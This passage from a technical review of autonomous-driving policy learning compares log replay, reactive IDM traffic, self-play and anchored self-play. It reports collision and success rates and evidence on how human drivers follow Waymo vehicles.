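| Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues, TrafficJams | 36.9% | 27.1–32.6% |
| *DRIVE*, highD | No comparison | 4.6%, possibly including close approaches |
| *DRIVE*, rounD (roundabouts) | No comparison | 4.7%, possibly including close approaches |
| Rezaee and Yadmellat, NGSIM | No comparison | 0.5% of short plans |

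The rates aren't comparable across studies because the drives differ in length and difficulty. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that a constraint module can help a planner that imitates people. Their module increased the average distance between collisions from 194 to about 250 metres at intersections and from 860 to as much as 1,187 metres in traffic jams. Even the improved distances are far too short for a real car. The module also had programmed labels for collisions, so it didn't have to infer safety from human restraint alone.

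In their intersection results, adding a constraint against getting stuck raised the distance covered from 86.1% to 87.9% of the human's, but it also raised collisions from 23.1% to 24.6%, since a car that spends less time stopped has more opportunities to hit something. The collision rate alone would not show the gain in distance.

Baert and colleagues also reduced collisions with their decision-tree rules from human highD drivers, but published only charts.

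### What log replay can't show

Log replay distorts collision rates most for cautious cars. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s. If the policy slows to 25 m/s to open a safer gap in front, the replayed car will keep its recorded speed and hit it six seconds later, whereas a human driver would have slowed down.

For this reason, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count at-fault collisions separately from all contact. The at-fault count excludes many crashes in which a replayed car rear-ends the ego vehicle. It also excludes any crash that the ego vehicle provoked by braking for no good reason, the kind of conflict that unnatural driving might cause.

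Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human ego driver merge, the replayed car slows down at the same moment regardless of what the policy does. A policy that copied the recorded drive exactly would also have no collisions, because the human driver didn't crash, and would score perfectly for human-likeness.

Replayed drivers follow their recorded trajectories whether the ego vehicle drives like a person or swerves at random. Scores from log replay therefore can't show that human-like driving helps other people anticipate the car.

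A simple alternative is to let the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for a driver's acceleration:

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\!\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the actual gap and $s^*$ the desired gap. The desired gap depends on the minimum gap at standstill $s_0$, the desired time gap $T$, the closing speed $\Delta v$, the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. Suppose the ego vehicle merges 30 metres in front of a driver when both are travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver has a desired speed of 35 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap of 2 metres and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the desired gap is 47 metres, so the driver brakes at about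 2 m/s².

These reactive drivers, too, only approximate human drivers. Wen, Jian and He fitted the formula to real drivers in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, and its simulated gaps were still off by 26% to 29% on drives not used in the fitting. The formula also covers only acceleration behind another car, so it doesn't predict whether a driver would change lanes or let someone merge.

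### Learning a reward or copying the driver

Constraint learning is an alternative to methods that copy people more directly, such as imitation learning. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained under their learned constraint may be better or worse than one trained by imitation, and that they have no definitive evidence either way.

Car-following is a fairly clean test of the alternatives. Wen and colleagues used inverse soft-Q learning, which infers a reward and a policy together from human drives, without a separate constraint. They tested it on 269 stretches of human driving from NGSIM. They scored it by dividing the typical error in the simulated gap by the typical size of the recorded gap, so zero is a perfect match.

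| Method | Error in the gap |
|---|---|
| Inverse soft-Q learning | 0.25 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | 0.27 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.29 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.34 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.40 |

The car in front follows its recorded path, which does little harm here because a leading driver seldom reacts to the car behind. In the invented five-gap example, a car that always keeps a 1-second gap would have an error of 0.54. The comparison is rough because the real tests start each simulated driver at the recorded gap, but it suggests how far a limit alone could fall short of reproducing the person's driving.

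The fitted formula, which has only five adjustable parameters, did almost as well as the best learning method. It is a reasonable starting point for anyone who wants human-like car-following and doesn't need a separate limit to reuse elsewhere.

### Learning from copies of itself

In self-play, one policy controls all the cars in a simulation and learns from their encounters. Because the cars react to one another, self-play avoids the main flaw of log replay. The largest demonstration is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025. It used no human driving data, and Sisask and colleagues report that its cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which they collided or left the road.

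That figure comes from traffic in which Gigaflow's policy drives every car. It shows that the cars coordinate extremely well with one another, but they could be using conventions that no person would understand. Gigaflow relies on its developers to prevent this. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, they had to tune nine reward terms one by one, and they also randomised conditions during training.

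Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, and their results show how much depends on such details. On a standard set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the policy that was better at completing routes had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The score is based on the share of each route completed, with deductions for breaking rules.

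The cars trained by self-play had no incentive to stop at stop signs, because the map marked stop and yield lines in the same way. They learned to yield to other traffic, but not to stop at an empty junction. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car drove through when it had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it yielded to someone but stopped before or after the sign. The remaining 14% created danger.

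Constraint learning should in principle pick up such a habit, since people stop even though it takes time. But it would also pick up the rolling stops that many drivers make.

Newer work makes the training traffic more varied. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars, whereas *SHRED* (2026) gives each kind of road user its own movement, rewards and goals. *SHRED* still uses no recorded human trajectories, so the only link between its driving conventions and those of real drivers is what its engineers specify.

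### Anchoring self-play to recorded driving

A small amount of recorded driving can supply that tie. Cornelisse and colleagues first train an anchor policy $\tau$ by behaviour cloning. They then train a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and add a penalty for departing from the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\;\|\;\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

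The average is over the observations $o$ that the new policy encounters, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The KL divergence is infinite if the new policy never does something that the anchor sometimes does. If the five gaps were actions, a car that always kept a 1-second gap would receive an infinite penalty, so this method directly discourages driving at the edge of what is allowed.

The penalty is much less effective at preventing things that people never do. A policy that copied the anchor 90% of the time and tailgated at a half-second gap the rest of the time would have a divergence of only 0.11. A constraint can forbid tailgating outright but doesn't shape the choice among permitted gaps, so engineers could sensibly combine the two.

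Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies on 10,000 unseen nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with the other road users replayed from the recording. They compared the policies with SMART, an imitation method they fine-tuned in simulation. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Method | Recorded driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Succeeded |
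|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of recorded driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the success rate barely changed because the anchored cars left the road more often. About 65% of the anchored policy's remaining collisions weren't its fault, compared with 22% for self-play alone, possibly because it waits for others more often and is then hit by replayed cars, which don't react to it.

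Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the anchored policies match recorded behaviour more closely on the metrics used in a public simulation contest. In one scene, the policy trained by self-play alone drives through narrow gaps, while the anchored policy lets other traffic pass.

The researchers took the demonstrations they call human only from the car that carried Waymo's sensors. Wen and colleagues treat that car as automated when they use Waymo's data. If Wen and colleagues are right, the anchor may have been trained partly on driving by Waymo's software. The replayed traffic in the test included human drivers, so the fall in at-fault collisions still suggests that the anchor helped the car fit in with people's movements.

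These rates are also much too high for real roads. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes amounts to one about every 21 minutes of driving. Scenes with unresponsive traffic are probably harder than ordinary driving, but the test does not show that the car is safe.

*SPACeR* uses a much larger anchor, a model trained on human driving that scores how human-like each action is during self-play. It reports results competitive with the best imitation methods. The half-hour anchor is more interesting for constraint learning because it needs about as little data as Gaurav and colleagues' experiment with 100 highD drives.

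### How people respond to automated cars on the road

Only real traffic can show whether other drivers have trouble with a car that drives differently. Hu and colleagues say that unpredictable automated cars can disrupt traffic. In their example, pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers hold up automated cars at intersections, which may reflect the cars' excessive caution more than their unpredictability.

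Wen and colleagues compared how people drive behind Waymo's automated cars with how they drive behind human-driven ones. They extracted 264 stretches of the first kind and 1,376 of the second from Waymo's recordings. They classified most of the following drivers as aggressive or non-aggressive.

| | Behind an automated car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average time gap, non-aggressive group | 2.75 s | 2.69 s |
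| Average time gap, aggressive group | 2.24 s | 1.98 s |
| Share of sorted drivers in the aggressive group | 56% | 29% |
| Average time gap, both groups together | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

The last two rows are calculated from the group sizes and averages in the paper. Within each group, people left more room behind the automated cars, but with the groups combined, the average gap was almost identical for the two sets of drivers. The researchers sorted each set separately, so the differences within groups may largely reflect where the boundaries between groups fell in each set.

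They also fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to every stretch and found significant differences in the desired time gap and maximum acceleration in both groups. But they ran ten tests, one for each of five parameters in two groups, and only the difference in the aggressive group's time gap would stay significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. So the evidence that people follow automated cars differently is suggestive at best.

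Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the car's unhumanlike driving caused it. Drivers can recognise a Waymo car by its sensors and may keep back or drive closer because of what they believe about automated cars. Researchers could separate the two explanations by driving the same car with its sensors visible and then hidden. The recordings also predate Waymo's more recent software. The followers averaged only about 35 km/h, so the recordings provide little evidence about motorway driving.

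The study does not count crashes, and the often-quoted share of automated-car crashes in which the car is hit from behind can mislead. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million kilometres and are hit from behind in three of them. An automated car that is also hit from behind three times over that distance, but has only one other crash, is hit from behind in 75% of its crashes instead of 30%. Its driving has caused no extra conflict, because it is hit from behind at the same rate per kilometre. To test the argument about predictability, researchers need that rate for automated and human-driven cars on the same kinds of road, and data on how hard each car braked just before the impact.
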